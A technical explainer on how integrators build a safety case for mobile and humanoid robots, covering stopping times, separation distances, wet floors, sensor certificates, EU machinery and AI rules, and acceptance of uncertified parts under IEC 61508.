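For each cable or data link between parts, the integrator must check that the rating of one of the connected parts already includes it, or else show that faults in the link can be ruled out or neglected. Each part's output must also trigger the next part correctly. For example, if a scanner signals "stop" by switching its output off, the controller must treat a dead input as a command to stop.

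### A humanoid whose stop has no failure rate

Ding and colleagues at Siemens applied the same split to a robot that needs power to stay upright. Their robot, a commercially available Unitree G1 EDU humanoid, picked up and dropped a 1-inch cube in a 3 m by 1.5 m cell. A conveyor enclosed most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side. If a person broke one of the curtain's beams or pressed the emergency stop, an external safety controller sent the robot a stop command over industrial Wi-Fi. Software on the robot's computer received the command and signaled the balancing software to bring the robot to a standstill.

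Certified parts cover detection and evaluation in this cell, but not the reaction. Cutting the power with contactors would make the robot fall, which could injure someone. The robot's minimum-risk state is a balanced standstill, which it can reach and hold only while its balancing software works. That software is proprietary, has no PFHD, and runs on an ordinary computer with no safety rating. The chain's PFHD is the sum of its parts' values, so the whole chain has no PFHD either, however reliable the light curtain is.

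Ding and colleagues do not claim PL e for the complete robot. They have not yet calculated a PFHD for the detection and evaluation devices in their cell, and rely on the emergency-stop reference to show that devices of this class can reach PL e. They also left the robot's LiDAR-based obstacle stop out of the safety argument, because nobody has established its performance level or its independence. Uncertainty about how to apply existing standards to humanoids extends beyond this cell. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that research was adapting key safety standards more slowly than the technology was advancing.

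The team broke down the time from a broken beam to a standstill.

| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms | data sheet |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | configured |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms | measured |
| Wireless link carries the command | 30–39 ms, with a cut-off at 192 ms | measured, with a configured cut-off |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5–20 ms | measured |
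| Robot reaches a standstill | 0.3–1.0 s | measured on video |

The longest times add up to 1.12 s, which Ding and colleagues round to 1.1 s. The last two stages, which no certificate covers, take all but 0.1 s of this. The stopping time varies partly because a robot with one foot in the air has to put it down before it can stand still, and stopping it too abruptly could knock it over.

Their total uses 39 ms for the wireless link, the longest delay they measured. But the link's watchdog, a timer that stops the robot if no valid message arrives in time, has a limit of 192 ms, so a message could take almost that long without triggering it. Using 192 ms gives a total of about 1.27 s, which is a better worst-case figure.

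To test the watchdog, the team cut communication in four ways: switching off the wireless access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its wired connection and stopping the safety controller. They tested each way three times. In all twelve trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 s and never fell.

This is encouraging, but twelve trials are too few for a strong claim. A robot that fell in one stop out of five would get through twelve stops without a fall about 7% of the time. The slowest trial also took about 0.1 s longer than the watchdog limit plus the stopping time, which add up to at most 1.19 s, although Ding and colleagues write that the times match. A stop may sometimes take more than the 1.0 s in the table. The team has left a full set of stopping distances at different speeds to a later study.

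### From stopping time to separation distance

A light curtain has to be far enough from the hazard that the machine stops before a person who has crossed the beams can reach it. Ding and colleagues use the formula from the older edition of ISO 13855:

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum separation distance and T is the total stopping time. K is a person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand. C allows for how far part of the body can pass through the curtain before the curtain detects it. For a curtain that detects objects at least d millimetres wide, C is 8 × (d − 14) mm, which is 128 mm when d is 30.

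For a person at walking speed and a T of 1.1 s, S is 1.76 m plus C, or about 2.03 m plus C with the watchdog's limit included. Both distances exceed the cell's short side of 1.5 m. If the open side is one of the long sides, a curtain along its edge would be too close to the robot wherever the robot stood in the cell. The curtain would have to stand outside the cell, or the robot would have to stop faster. Ding and colleagues don't publish a value for S, but they say that the calculation justifies mounting the curtain at an offset, and that the robot's speed also counts because it may be walking towards the curtain.

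The 2024 edition handles this last point explicitly. As Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains, the formula for a machine that itself moves is now

S = K × T + DDS + SM + Z

DDS replaces C as the allowance for reaching past the safeguard. SM is the distance the machine travels while it stops. Z covers things like measurement error, reflections and brakes that weaken with age.

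ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) covers people aged 14 and over and does not consider running, jumping or falling, so its formula gives no safe distance for a child who runs in through the example site's open yard gate. If a specific type of machine has its own standard, that standard's distances take precedence over these general ones.

### How a wet floor changes the distance

ISO notes that the stopping time T typically includes allowances for environmental factors such as friction, so a separation distance is valid only for certain floors. The example robot shows how much this can matter. If t is the reaction time from detection to the start of braking and a is the deceleration, a robot moving at speed v stops within

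d = v × t + v² / (2a)

The new motor drives brake with only about a quarter of the available grip, so that the robot does not skid or shed its load. They decelerate the robot at 1.0 m/s² on the dry hall floor and 0.5 m/s² on a wet one, so its stopping distances are longer than those calculated earlier for locked wheels. If the reaction time is 0.2 s, the robot stops from 1.0 m/s in 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 m on the dry floor and 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2 m on the wet one.

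If an integrator sets the scanner's protective field to 0.7 m after tests on a dry floor, the robot will run half a metre too far on a wet one. It can then hit a person standing still, even though the scanner, controller and drives all work as designed and the PFHD is unchanged. To stop within 0.7 m on the wet floor, the robot must travel no faster than about 0.74 m/s.

That speed protects someone who stands still, but a person walking towards the robot also moves closer while it brakes. The following table shows the sum of the two distances, using 1.6 m/s for the person and leaving out the allowances DDS and Z.

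| Floor and speed | Time to stop | Robot travels | Person walks | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 1.0 m/s | 1.20 s | 0.70 m | 1.92 m | 2.62 m |
| Wet, 1.0 m/s | 2.20 s | 1.20 m | 3.52 m | 4.72 m |
| Wet, 0.74 m/s | 1.68 s | 0.70 m | 2.69 m | 3.38 m |
| Wet, 0.58 m/s | 1.36 s | 0.45 m | 2.18 m | 2.63 m |

At 0.74 m/s the robot travels no further while stopping than it does on the dry floor, but it takes almost half a second longer to stop, and the person walks another 0.77 m in that extra time. To restore the original separation, the robot has to slow to about 0.58 m/s.

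The robot may not always need to stop completely before contact. ISO measures stopping distance only up to the point where the intended risk reduction is achieved, and accepts that a machine may still be moving then. An integrator could argue that a light robot moving at 0.1 m/s is harmless to an adult who walks into it, but would need evidence, such as contact forces measured with the full payload.

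Pilz advises using the highest of ten stopping-time measurements. Ten stops on a dry floor give only a dry-floor value, so the integrator should repeat the measurements on the wettest floor that the operational domain allows, with the heaviest permitted load. The integrator can then either size the scanner's field for the wet floor at all times, which will cause more unnecessary stops in narrow aisles, or set a lower speed limit for wet floors. The lower limit works only if the robot, or a person on site, can reliably detect when the floor is wet.

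## Checking what a part's certificate covers

The example robot's scanner adds 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ per hour to the failure rate of the stop. The scanner's maker supplies this figure, which holds only if the integrator mounts, tests and uses the scanner as the maker requires. The certificate is usually short, and most of the requirements are in a manual that can run to nearly 200 pages. The integrator compares both documents with the operational domain, row by row, to find site conditions that the maker did not allow for.

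### Reading a certificate

exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026), dated 29 June, fits on two pages. It covers the ADAR, a 3D ultrasonic sensor made by the Norwegian company Sonair. exida, a certification company, defines the safety function as detecting people, body parts or hazardous objects above a minimum size in a protective zone, and then putting the machine into a safe state. The sensor has other outputs as well. According to the data sheet, Sonair's *ADAR One*, it also provides two warning zones and a 3D point cloud, but only the protective zone controls the safe output. If the navigation software uses the point cloud to steer round people, the certificate is no evidence that it will find them.

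exida rates the sensor at SIL 2 and PL d, and does not allow its use in a safety function that needs a higher level. The PFHD is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The failure rates behind this figure show how much it depends on self-diagnosis. In a billion hours, the sensor would have 2,951 dangerous failures, or about one every 38 years. Its diagnostics would detect 2,801 of them, and only the other 150 count towards the PFHD. If the robot did not stop when the sensor signalled a fault, the rate would be 2.95 × 10⁻⁶, about twenty times higher and in the PL c band. The integrator therefore has to show that nothing in the robot delays or overrides the fault signal.

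The certificate applies to one hardware version, software version 2.0.0 and version 1.1 of the safety manual. If the next delivery has newer software, the integrator needs a new certificate or a statement from exida that the old one still applies. exida also requires the integrator to calculate the PFHD of the whole safety function. Replacing the scanner with this sensor would raise the example robot's total PFHD in the hall from 9.3 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.63 × 10⁻⁷, which is still low enough for PL d.

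The certificate gives no temperature limits, but Sonair's data sheet limits the sensor to 0 to 50 °C and 10 to 95% humidity. The sensor could therefore work in the heated hall, where ultrasound might detect the glass partition that a laser misses, but not in the yard on a January night at −8 °C. *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety*, an article in the trade magazine New Equipment Digest, describes the sensor as cleared for mobile robots and humanoids. However, exida certified only the sensor, not any robot that carries it.

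### Parts developed for an assumed robot

A sensor maker does not know which robot will carry its product, so it assumes a typical machine and site, works out what the sensor would have to do there, and develops the sensor to meet those requirements. ISO 26262, the car standard, calls a part developed this way a *safety element out of context*. Similarly, under IEC 61508 the supplier sells a "compliant item" with a safety manual. In both cases the integrator has to confirm that the supplier's assumptions are true of the actual robot and site. If an assumption is false, the certificate is still genuine but does not support the safety case.

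Some assumptions are easy to overlook. SICK's *outdoorScan3* (2023), the manual for a safety laser scanner that can work outdoors, restricts the scanner to industrial areas that are closed to the public and entered only by briefed adults. The example yard has a gate that may be open on Fridays for deliveries. The beam would hit an unbriefed delivery driver's legs as well as anyone else's, but the driver's entry would still be outside the scanner's intended use.

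Another assumption, given in a note beside the formula for sizing a vehicle's protective field, is that a person recognises the danger and stands still. SICK's examples therefore count only the vehicle's speed. That may be reasonable for a large truck with a flashing light, but it is harder to defend for a small, quiet robot that meets someone walking backwards with a pallet jack.

When an assumption fails, the integrator can change the site, for instance by locking the gate, or extend the claim with its own evidence. For the second option, SICK requires a new risk assessment, a comparison of intended and actual use, a systematic analysis and a validation of the safety function.

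### An outdoor scanner in the example yard

The outdoorScan3 scanner measures distance by timing the echoes of infrared pulses, which a rotating mirror spreads over a flat 275-degree fan. SICK rates it at SIL 2 and PL d, with a PFHD of 8 × 10⁻⁸ and a mission time of 20 years. These ratings apply to the protective field, which extends up to 4 m. The scanner can also monitor warning fields up to 40 m away, but SICK forbids their use for safety.

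The scanner and the ultrasonic sensor are both Type 3 devices under IEC 61496, the standard for equipment that detects people without contact and switches off a hazard. Part 1 sets general requirements, and Part 3 is specific to laser scanners. exida lists only Part 1 for the ultrasonic sensor, so a buyer should ask for the assessment report to see which targets and disturbances the assessors considered. IEC TS 62998 applies to sensors that protect people in uses that a product standard does not fully cover. SICK gives the scanner performance class D under IEC TS 62998 and recommends the document to integrators who want to go beyond the scanner's intended use.

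The table below compares SICK's limits with illustrative conditions for the example site.

| Condition on the site | Limit in the manual | Within it? |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol at −8 °C | −25 to 50 °C in operation | yes |
| Restart at −14 °C after a power cut | at least −10 °C at switch-on | no, until something warms the scanner |
| Steady rain, 4 mm/h | up to 10 mm/h | yes, with a hood or sheltered mounting |
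| Thunderstorm, 25 mm/h | up to 10 mm/h | no |
| Snow, 5 mm/h as meltwater | up to 3 mm/h | no |
| Fog with 30 m visibility | at least 50 m | no, unless the field is much smaller |
| Direct summer sun on the window, 90,000 lux | up to 40,000 lux | no, so the scanner needs shade |
| Dark trousers that reflect 5% of the beam | at least 1.8% | yes |
| Glass partition | no detection of transparent objects | no |
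| Delivery driver without a briefing | briefed adults only | no |

The comparison also shows a gap in the first version of the operational domain, which deliberately limits the film of water or dirt on the scanner's window rather than the rain itself. Raindrops in the air can disturb a scanner even when its window is clean, and SICK states its limits as rainfall, snowfall and visibility. The domain needs a row for each of these, and someone on the site needs a rain gauge and a marker post 50 m away to check them.

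SICK is less clear about what happens above 10 mm/h. In the manual, it does not guarantee detection outside the specified ambient conditions. *How the outdoorScan3 handles rain*, a SICK web page for customers, describes the scanner as usable at 10 to 30 mm/h with suitable weather protection, though it will occasionally mistake the rain for an object and stop the machine. Above 30 mm/h, the scanner switches to its safe state by itself. The web page also calls rain just under 10 mm/h "moderate", while the manual calls 10 mm/h "strong". An integrator should keep to the manual's 10 mm/h unless SICK confirms a higher limit in writing.

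Within the limits, bad weather mostly causes unnecessary stops. SICK expects the scanner to be available about 99% of the time at the stated limits for rain, snow and fog, based on a simulation that used real measurements. If the other 1% is spread evenly, a 90-minute patrol would lose about 54 seconds. But staff who see a robot stop every few minutes for no visible reason may be tempted to bypass the scanner.

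The example robot has two further problems of this kind. It moves between a warm hall and a cold yard, and SICK warns that the rapid change in temperature can leave condensation on the scanner's window. The yard may also be so empty that the scanner receives no echo for a long period, which it treats as tampering and responds to by switching off the machine. SICK provides a setting for large areas that disables this check, but someone must then regularly make sure nothing is blocking the window.

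### What the weather setting costs in distance

To reach 99% availability, the scanner has to detect an object in four successive scans before it reacts, instead of the default two. Each scan takes 40 ms and the output another 35 ms, so the response time rises from 115 to 195 ms. If the example robot's controller and drives take another 85 ms, the total reaction time is 0.20 s with two scans, as in the earlier stopping calculations, and 0.28 s with four.

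SICK then adds several allowances to the stopping distance:

- 65 mm for measurement tolerance
- 350 mm if there is a retroreflector within 6 m of the field, such as the reflective strip on a pair of work trousers
- 150 mm for a person's foot if the vehicle's ground clearance is below 120 mm
- an allowance for brake wear, which comes from the vehicle's documentation and is taken here as 50 mm

These add up to 0.615 m. The table below gives the field length with four scans, using the example robot's illustrative braking figures. The last column also allows for a person walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, which SICK's examples leave out.

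| Floor and speed | Person stands still | Person walks towards the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, 1.0 m/s | 1.40 m | 3.44 m |
| Wet, 1.0 m/s | 1.90 m | 5.54 m |
| Wet, 0.74 m/s | 1.37 m | 4.19 m |
| Wet, 0.58 m/s | 1.11 m | 3.42 m |

The scanner's protective field can't extend beyond 4 m. When the robot drives at full speed on a wet floor, that is enough to protect a person who stands still but not one who keeps walking. On a wet floor, the field is long enough to protect a walking person only at speeds up to about 0.70 m/s.

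Fog is more restrictive. When visibility falls below 50 m, SICK recommends a field no longer than 2 m, with the scanner set to detect objects of 50 mm instead of 70 mm. On a wet floor, the robot would then have to slow to about 0.25 m/s to protect a walking person, so the integrator may prefer to keep it indoors.

### Weather and the uncertified sensors

The robot's mapping LiDAR and camera work at longer distances than the scanner, so fog affects them more. A rough calculation shows how much. Meteorologists define visibility, in the sense SICK uses, as the distance over which fog removes 95% of the light in a beam. If that distance is V, the share of light left after a path of length x is

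share = 0.05^(x / V)

A laser pulse travels to the target and back, so x is twice the distance. A camera image loses contrast over the one-way distance, because scattered light also brightens the dark parts of the scene. The results below use V = 50 m.

| Distance to the person | Laser light left | Image contrast left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 62% | 79% |
| 10 m | 30% | 55% |
| 20 m | 9% | 30% |
| 40 m | 0.8% | 9% |

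At 4 m the scanner still gets most of its light back, so its main problem in fog is echoes from the droplets. At 40 m a LiDAR gets less than 1% of its normal signal and may miss a person. The calculation leaves out many things, including the droplets' echoes, water on the lens and any filtering in the sensor's software, so it can't replace a trial with the actual sensors.

A certified scanner must respond safely when it can no longer detect objects reliably. For example, the outdoorScan3 switches off its safety outputs when its window gets too dirty. An ordinary LiDAR sold for mapping may not be required to do this. It can return fewer points, or none, and the navigation software may treat the missing points as free space. The integrator should therefore test what these sensors output as conditions get worse, as well as their detection range. A simple test is to place a dark, leg-sized target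 at several distances in the yard in dry weather, rain, fog and low sun, and record how often each sensor detects it, along with the rainfall and visibility each time. Spray-rig tests are a useful supplement, but artificial drops may differ from natural rain in size and speed.

### Why certified parts do not make a certified robot

Even if every part came with a certificate, each certificate would be valid only if the rest of the robot worked as intended. Several hazards arise only when the parts are combined.

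One is the 85-degree blind sector behind the scanner, which covers 275 degrees. If the example robot reverses off its charger, it moves into this sector, so the integrator has to add a second scanner, have the robot turn on the spot or fence off the charging point.

A scanner's certificate does not ensure that the right protective field is selected. A robot that drives at different speeds needs fields of different lengths, and something must select the right one. If ordinary navigation software does this, a bug could make it report 0.58 m/s while the robot is moving at 1.0 m/s on a wet floor. The scanner would then monitor a field of 3.42 m when it needs 5.54 m, even though it is working as certified. The speed signal is therefore part of the safety function and must meet the same safety level as the rest of the chain. Certified motor drives that monitor speed can supply it. The scanner also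 needs time to change fields, 28 ms for a signal over the network plus any delays before the signal arrives, so the robot must not speed up until the longer field is active.

SICK suggests mounting the scanner so that its beam is about 150 mm above the floor. As the robot approaches the foot of a 5-degree ramp, the level beam hits the ramp about 1.7 m up the slope, so a protective field longer than that makes the robot stop for the ramp itself. At the top, the ground slopes down away from the beam. According to SICK, the scanner reliably detects people who are lying down only if the beam is no more than 200 mm above the ground. The beam is already higher than that 0.6 m beyond the crest, and at 4 m it is half a metre up. The robot could therefore miss a person who has fallen on the ramp until its front wheels go over the crest.

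SICK's manual is inconsistent about this height. The planning chapter gives a maximum of 200 mm, but the instructions for testing a vehicle specify "at least 200 mm". Only the maximum fits the stated purpose of detecting people on the ground, so the testing instruction is probably a mistake. An integrator who relied on it could make the problem worse, and should ask SICK to confirm the correct requirement.

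The certificate also depends on regular checks after delivery. SICK requires that someone check the scanner's field of view and mounting at least once a month and test its detection at least once a year. For the detection test, someone places a black cylinder in the robot's path and checks that the robot stops in time, then repeats this for every protective field. Many sites will need some of the checks daily. If the site owner has nobody to do them, the integrator cannot rely on the scanner's rating.

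Standards for complete robots deal with some of these problems, but none quite matches the example robot. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, has a new edition from 2025. Part 1 covers the robot as its maker sells it, and Part 2 covers the application that an integrator builds around it. The standard is mainly about robot arms, so it would matter if the integrator added one to the chassis. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, which are closer to a patrolling vehicle. ISO 25785-1 is for mobile robots that must balance actively, including humanoids. ISO was still drafting it in 2025, and an integrator should check its status in ISO's catalogue before citing it, because a draft can change and is not a sound basis for claiming conformity.

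### Who answers in law

In European law, the integrator is normally the robot's manufacturer. *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary of the new Machinery Regulation by the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), lists the manufacturer's duties. The manufacturer must design the machine to meet the essential health and safety requirements, write the technical documentation and carry out the conformity assessment. It must then sign the EU declaration of conformity, attach the CE marking and provide instructions that users can understand. The manufacturer still has all of these duties for the robot even if the scanner has its own CE mark.

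Suppliers sell parts under two legal headings, and the paperwork shows which one applies. A safety component, such as the scanner, has its own declaration of conformity and CE marking. *Partly completed machinery* is an assembly that is almost a machine but, according to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, cannot perform a specific application on its own. A bare chassis sold for building into other machines may fall under this heading. If so, it comes with a declaration of incorporation and assembly instructions, and its maker is responsible only for the requirements that apply to the chassis itself. An integrator who receives a declaration of incorporation should expect much of the safety work to remain.

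The EU's new machinery rules apply from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA and later official documents, although the European Parliament's early summary, *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), gives 14 January. The law firm Baker McKenzie says machines that reach the market before the rules apply must comply with the old directive of 2006. exida issued the ultrasonic sensor's certificate under that directive, so anyone who plans to buy the sensor later in 2027 should ask Sonair how it will show that the sensor meets the new rules.

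Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, but the European Parliament lists six categories that an outside body must assess. Two of them concern machine learning. The first covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. The second covers machines with such a system built in, if nobody has sold that system separately as a safety component. For machines in the second category, the outside body assesses only the learning system.

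The example robot's person detector may fall into the second category, because it uses machine learning and triggers the early slowdown, which is a safety function. But the detector is a pretrained model that doesn't change in use, and it is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers all systems whose behaviour came from training or only those that keep learning after delivery. Baker McKenzie reported in November 2025 that the European Commission expected to publish guidance on the regulation in 2026. If the guidance doesn't give a clear answer, the integrator should ask an assessment body well before the robot is due on site.

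The integrator may be able to avoid the question by limiting the robot to speeds at which the scanner alone protects a walking adult. It could then remove the detector from the safety case and use it only to make the patrol smoother. But if people are in danger whenever the detector fails, the robot still relies on it for safety, even if the safety case leaves it out.

### The 2026 amendment on artificial intelligence

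Until July 2026, an integrator whose robot used AI for a safety function faced two overlapping laws, the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and largely removed machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of the equipment affected.

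The amendment keeps the Machinery Regulation's start date of 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document, which also confirms that the regulation and this part of the amendment apply in Northern Ireland. For up to a year and a half after that date, machines with AI safety functions will have to meet the general health and safety requirements before the detailed AI requirements exist. In the meantime, manufacturers may use AI Act standards that the EU has formally recognised. EUROGIP noted in August that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the Machinery Regulation.

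KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, describes the change as a late proposal that remained contentious for a long time. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the interval a "two-year limbo" and objects that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. EUROGIP is milder, saying that lawmakers meant to reorganise the duties rather than abolish them, but it expects the result to depend on what the Commission writes.

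The amendment also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component, which will determine which machines the new AI requirements cover. A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The European Union lets the provider determine that purpose, and excludes systems meant solely for convenience or better performance. A detector sold for counting visitors would therefore have no safety function as its supplier sells it. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people, so an integrator who makes the robot's slowdown depend on that detector can't rely on the supplier's description. The supplier has probably never tested the detector for this purpose, and the integrator will have to find the evidence itself.

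## Accepting a part that has no certificate

The example robot's laser scanner leaves an 85-degree blind sector behind the robot. Suppose the integrator wants the robot to reverse in the yard and plans to cover this sector with a small infrared distance sensor. Like the robot, the sensor and its figures are illustrative. The sensor is cheap and sells widely, but it has no safety certificate, and its supplier keeps the firmware (the software built into the device) secret. If the sensor misses someone, the robot may reverse into them, so stopping for a person behind the robot has the same target as stopping for a person in front, PL d.

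The integrator could replace the sensor with a certified one, such as a second laser scanner. Alternatively, the integrator could remove the sensor's safety role by having the robot turn on the spot instead of reversing, and use the sensor only to avoid scraping pallets. If the sensor has to protect people, the integrator must either assess how the supplier developed it or rely on its service record (its hours and failures in earlier use). A safety monitor can reduce how much the integrator has to prove about a part. Learned models need a different kind of evidence.

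Replacing a sensor is usually the simplest choice, but replacing a whole chassis can be difficult. On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission stopped authorising new models of foreign-made mobile robots. Bethel, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* that few American research robots exist and that even those assembled in the US depend on foreign motors, sensors and wiring. They also write that there is no established method for certifying the safety and security of a robot component before it goes into service. exida and others do certify protective sensors, so this claim is too strong for them, but it is closer to the truth for a chassis with its own drives and firmware.

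Taking away a part's safety role works only if the part cannot interfere with the parts that still have one. *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, requires software with both safety and ordinary functions to be treated entirely as safety software unless the developer can show that the functions are independent. The example robot's navigation software can stay outside the safety case for the stop if it runs on its own computer and cannot delay or cancel the stop.

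### The three routes in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 accepts software that existed before the project began if the integrator can justify it by one of three routes: compliant development, proven in use, or an assessment of non-compliant development.

*Compliant development* means that the supplier followed IEC 61508 at the required SIL from the start. The integrator checks that the certificate covers the exact release and suits the robot's hardware. The supplier discloses less to the buyer than on any other route, because a certification body has usually examined the design already. The infrared sensor can't be accepted this way because its supplier had no IEC 61508 process.

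*Proven in use* relies on the service record. The 61508 Association expects auditable records of how many copies are running, and does not count blocks of untraceable licences because they may not be in use. The supplier must also have controlled every version throughout the period and kept a database of faults reported by its staff and customers. The integrator then has to show that the new use resembles the old one and compare the resulting failure rate, at a stated level of confidence, with the SIL target.

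This route has limits even when the record is excellent. IEC TS 61508-3-1, the specification on reusing software, covers proven-in-use claims for SIL 1 and SIL 2 functions, according to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. That range includes a PL d stop but not a PL e stop. The equipment maker Omron says in *Can An E/E/PE Safety-Related System Contain Hardware And/Or Software* that proven in use can replace only the design requirements aimed at systematic failures. The integrator still needs figures for random hardware failures, an acceptable hardware architecture and a safe response to detected faults.

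*Assessment of non-compliant development* is for software with too few hours in service. The integrator writes a full specification of what the software must do in the robot, then gathers design documents, reviews of all the code, test results and an analysis of how the software could fail. Functions the robot does not need must be removed, disabled, isolated or shown by tests to be harmless. The supplier must disclose more for this route than for the others, and may have nothing suitable to disclose. Energiforsk's *COTS digital devices in safety critical industries* (2019), a review by a Swedish energy research organisation, notes that even high-quality components are hard to justify if their makers worked to older or different standards.

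An integrator can combine the routes. For example, an old release with a long record might be proven in use, an assessment might cover the changes since then, and the supplier might follow IEC 61508 from now on. Whichever routes it takes, the integrator needs a safety manual that defines the software's configuration, assumptions and limits, with evidence for each claim. The integrator may produce missing evidence itself, but if neither it nor the supplier has any, The 61508 Association rules out using the software for safety.

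Open-source software such as ROS 2 has almost the opposite problem from the infrared sensor. Anyone can read the code, which helps assessors, but they can't tell from download counts how many robots ran a given release, for how long, or what went wrong.

### How the UK nuclear sector assesses smart devices

Nuclear sites have dealt with secretive suppliers for years, because simple electromechanical instruments are disappearing from the market and being replaced by *smart devices*, which are sensors, actuators, relays and similar parts that contain a microprocessor. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, which attended the Manchester workshop, sets out its expectations for these devices in *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023). A smart device has limited functions, and its user can adjust a few settings but cannot reprogram it. The infrared sensor fits this description.

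The site operator needs two kinds of evidence. *Production excellence* means the supplier developed the device well, which assessors in Britain usually judge against IEC 61508. *Independent confidence-building* means people outside the supplier's organisation examine the finished product, if possible by different methods. If the evidence of one kind is strong, ONR may ask for less of the other, but both have to be sound.

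Most commercial devices have gaps in their development evidence. The operator may be able to show that a small gap is harmless, for example by using staff CVs to compensate for the lack of a formal training programme. Larger gaps require *compensating activities* aimed at the specific weakness. In examples from an Energiforsk presentation on British practice, the operator reviews CVs, the manufacturer tests software modules, and either can run statistical tests.

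The amount of checking depends on the device's safety class. The following table summarises ONR's example, which is not a fixed list.

| | Class 3 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development judged against | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| Type and commissioning tests, maintenance records, earlier use, maker's track record, analysis of hardware failures | expected | expected | expected |
| Review and analysis of source code, independent certification | if needed | expected | expected |
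| Statistical testing, independent safety assessment, review of software tools | if needed | if needed | expected |

Class 2 covers functions that fail dangerously once every 100 to 1,000 years. That is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, almost exactly the PL d band, so under nuclear standards the integrator would have to try to obtain the infrared sensor's source code.

Suppliers often refuse to share the information needed to assess a part. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026), written by regulators and technical bodies from nine countries, lists the usual reasons. Suppliers want to protect their intellectual property, worry about exposing faults, lack the time, or believe that an existing certificate should be enough. The nuclear market is also too small to give buyers much influence. For a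 device that may fail once in 100 demands, the task force prefers analysis of the source code. If the supplier refuses to provide it, the operator must document its attempts to get it, show that no simpler or already justified device is available, and run statistical tests. The last option is to use several different devices, with a worst-case failure estimate for each and an argument that they will not fail together.

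Much of this is useful for robots. The task force requires the operator to confirm that the installed device is the version that was assessed, and warns that a supplier may put a microprocessor into a formerly simple product without the buyer noticing. ONR accepts a general assessment of a device for many sites if each site checks the restrictions against its own use. An integrator that builds thirty robots could likewise assess a motor controller once and check it against each operational domain. ONR also expects a search for wider problems if the independent checks find many faults, because correcting only those faults leaves the process that produced them in doubt.

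The method suits sensors, motor controllers and battery monitors better than navigation software. One smart sensor that the task force mentions had 16,000 lines of code for sensing and another 100,000 for its communication link. Navigation software is usually far more complex, and integrators routinely modify it, so it is not a smart device in ONR's sense. A small robot firm probably has less influence over suppliers than a nuclear operator, so it may do better to ask for source code access before placing a large order than after choosing the part.

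### How many hours without a failure

If the supplier will not share its development records, the integrator may turn to the service record. To get a failure rate from it, assume that dangerous failures occur independently and at a constant average rate λ per hour. The probability of having none in t hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λt)

The higher the true rate, the luckier a clean record would have to be. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

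e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / t ≈ 3 / t

To show with 95% confidence that a part's dangerous failure rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper end of the PL d band, the integrator needs about 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. One sensor would take 342 years to accumulate those hours, but a thousand sensors running day and night would take about 18 weeks. For 99% confidence, the integrator needs 4.6 million hours. If one dangerous failure occurs, 95% confidence requires 4.7 million hours in total.

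The infrared sensor cannot use the whole PL d allowance, because the other parts of the stop function need some of it. On the ramp, the safety controller, motor drives and holding brakes together account for 2.13 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. That leaves 7.87 × 10⁻⁷ for the sensor, and showing that it meets this limit takes 3.8 million hours. The calculations below use the round figure of 10⁻⁶ for the sensor instead.

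For a device that acts only when something calls on it, engineers count demands instead of hours. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is no higher than p takes about 3/p demands without a failure. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, which is why ONR quotes about 46,000 failure-free tests for a probability of 10⁻⁴. At 50% confidence, about 7,000 would be enough.

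A PFHD covers only breakdowns, while a service record has the advantage of also counting the times a sensor missed a person because raindrops scattered the beam. But the record provides evidence about rain only to the extent that the sensor was used in rain.

### Moving the part to a wetter site

Suppose customers have used the infrared sensor for 3 million hours without a missed person, which just meets the target. Only 2% of those hours, or 60,000, were in rain. At the new site it rains for 20% of the robot's working time. The integrator can calculate a separate limit for each kind of weather and weight each limit by the share of time the robot will spend in that weather.

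| | Hours in the record | 95% limit, per hour | Share of time at the new site | Contribution, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 60,000 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 20% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Dry | 2,940,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 80% | 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | 3,000,000 | | | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The combined limit is more than ten times too high, even though the sensor has never failed. Each of the two limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the integrator can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

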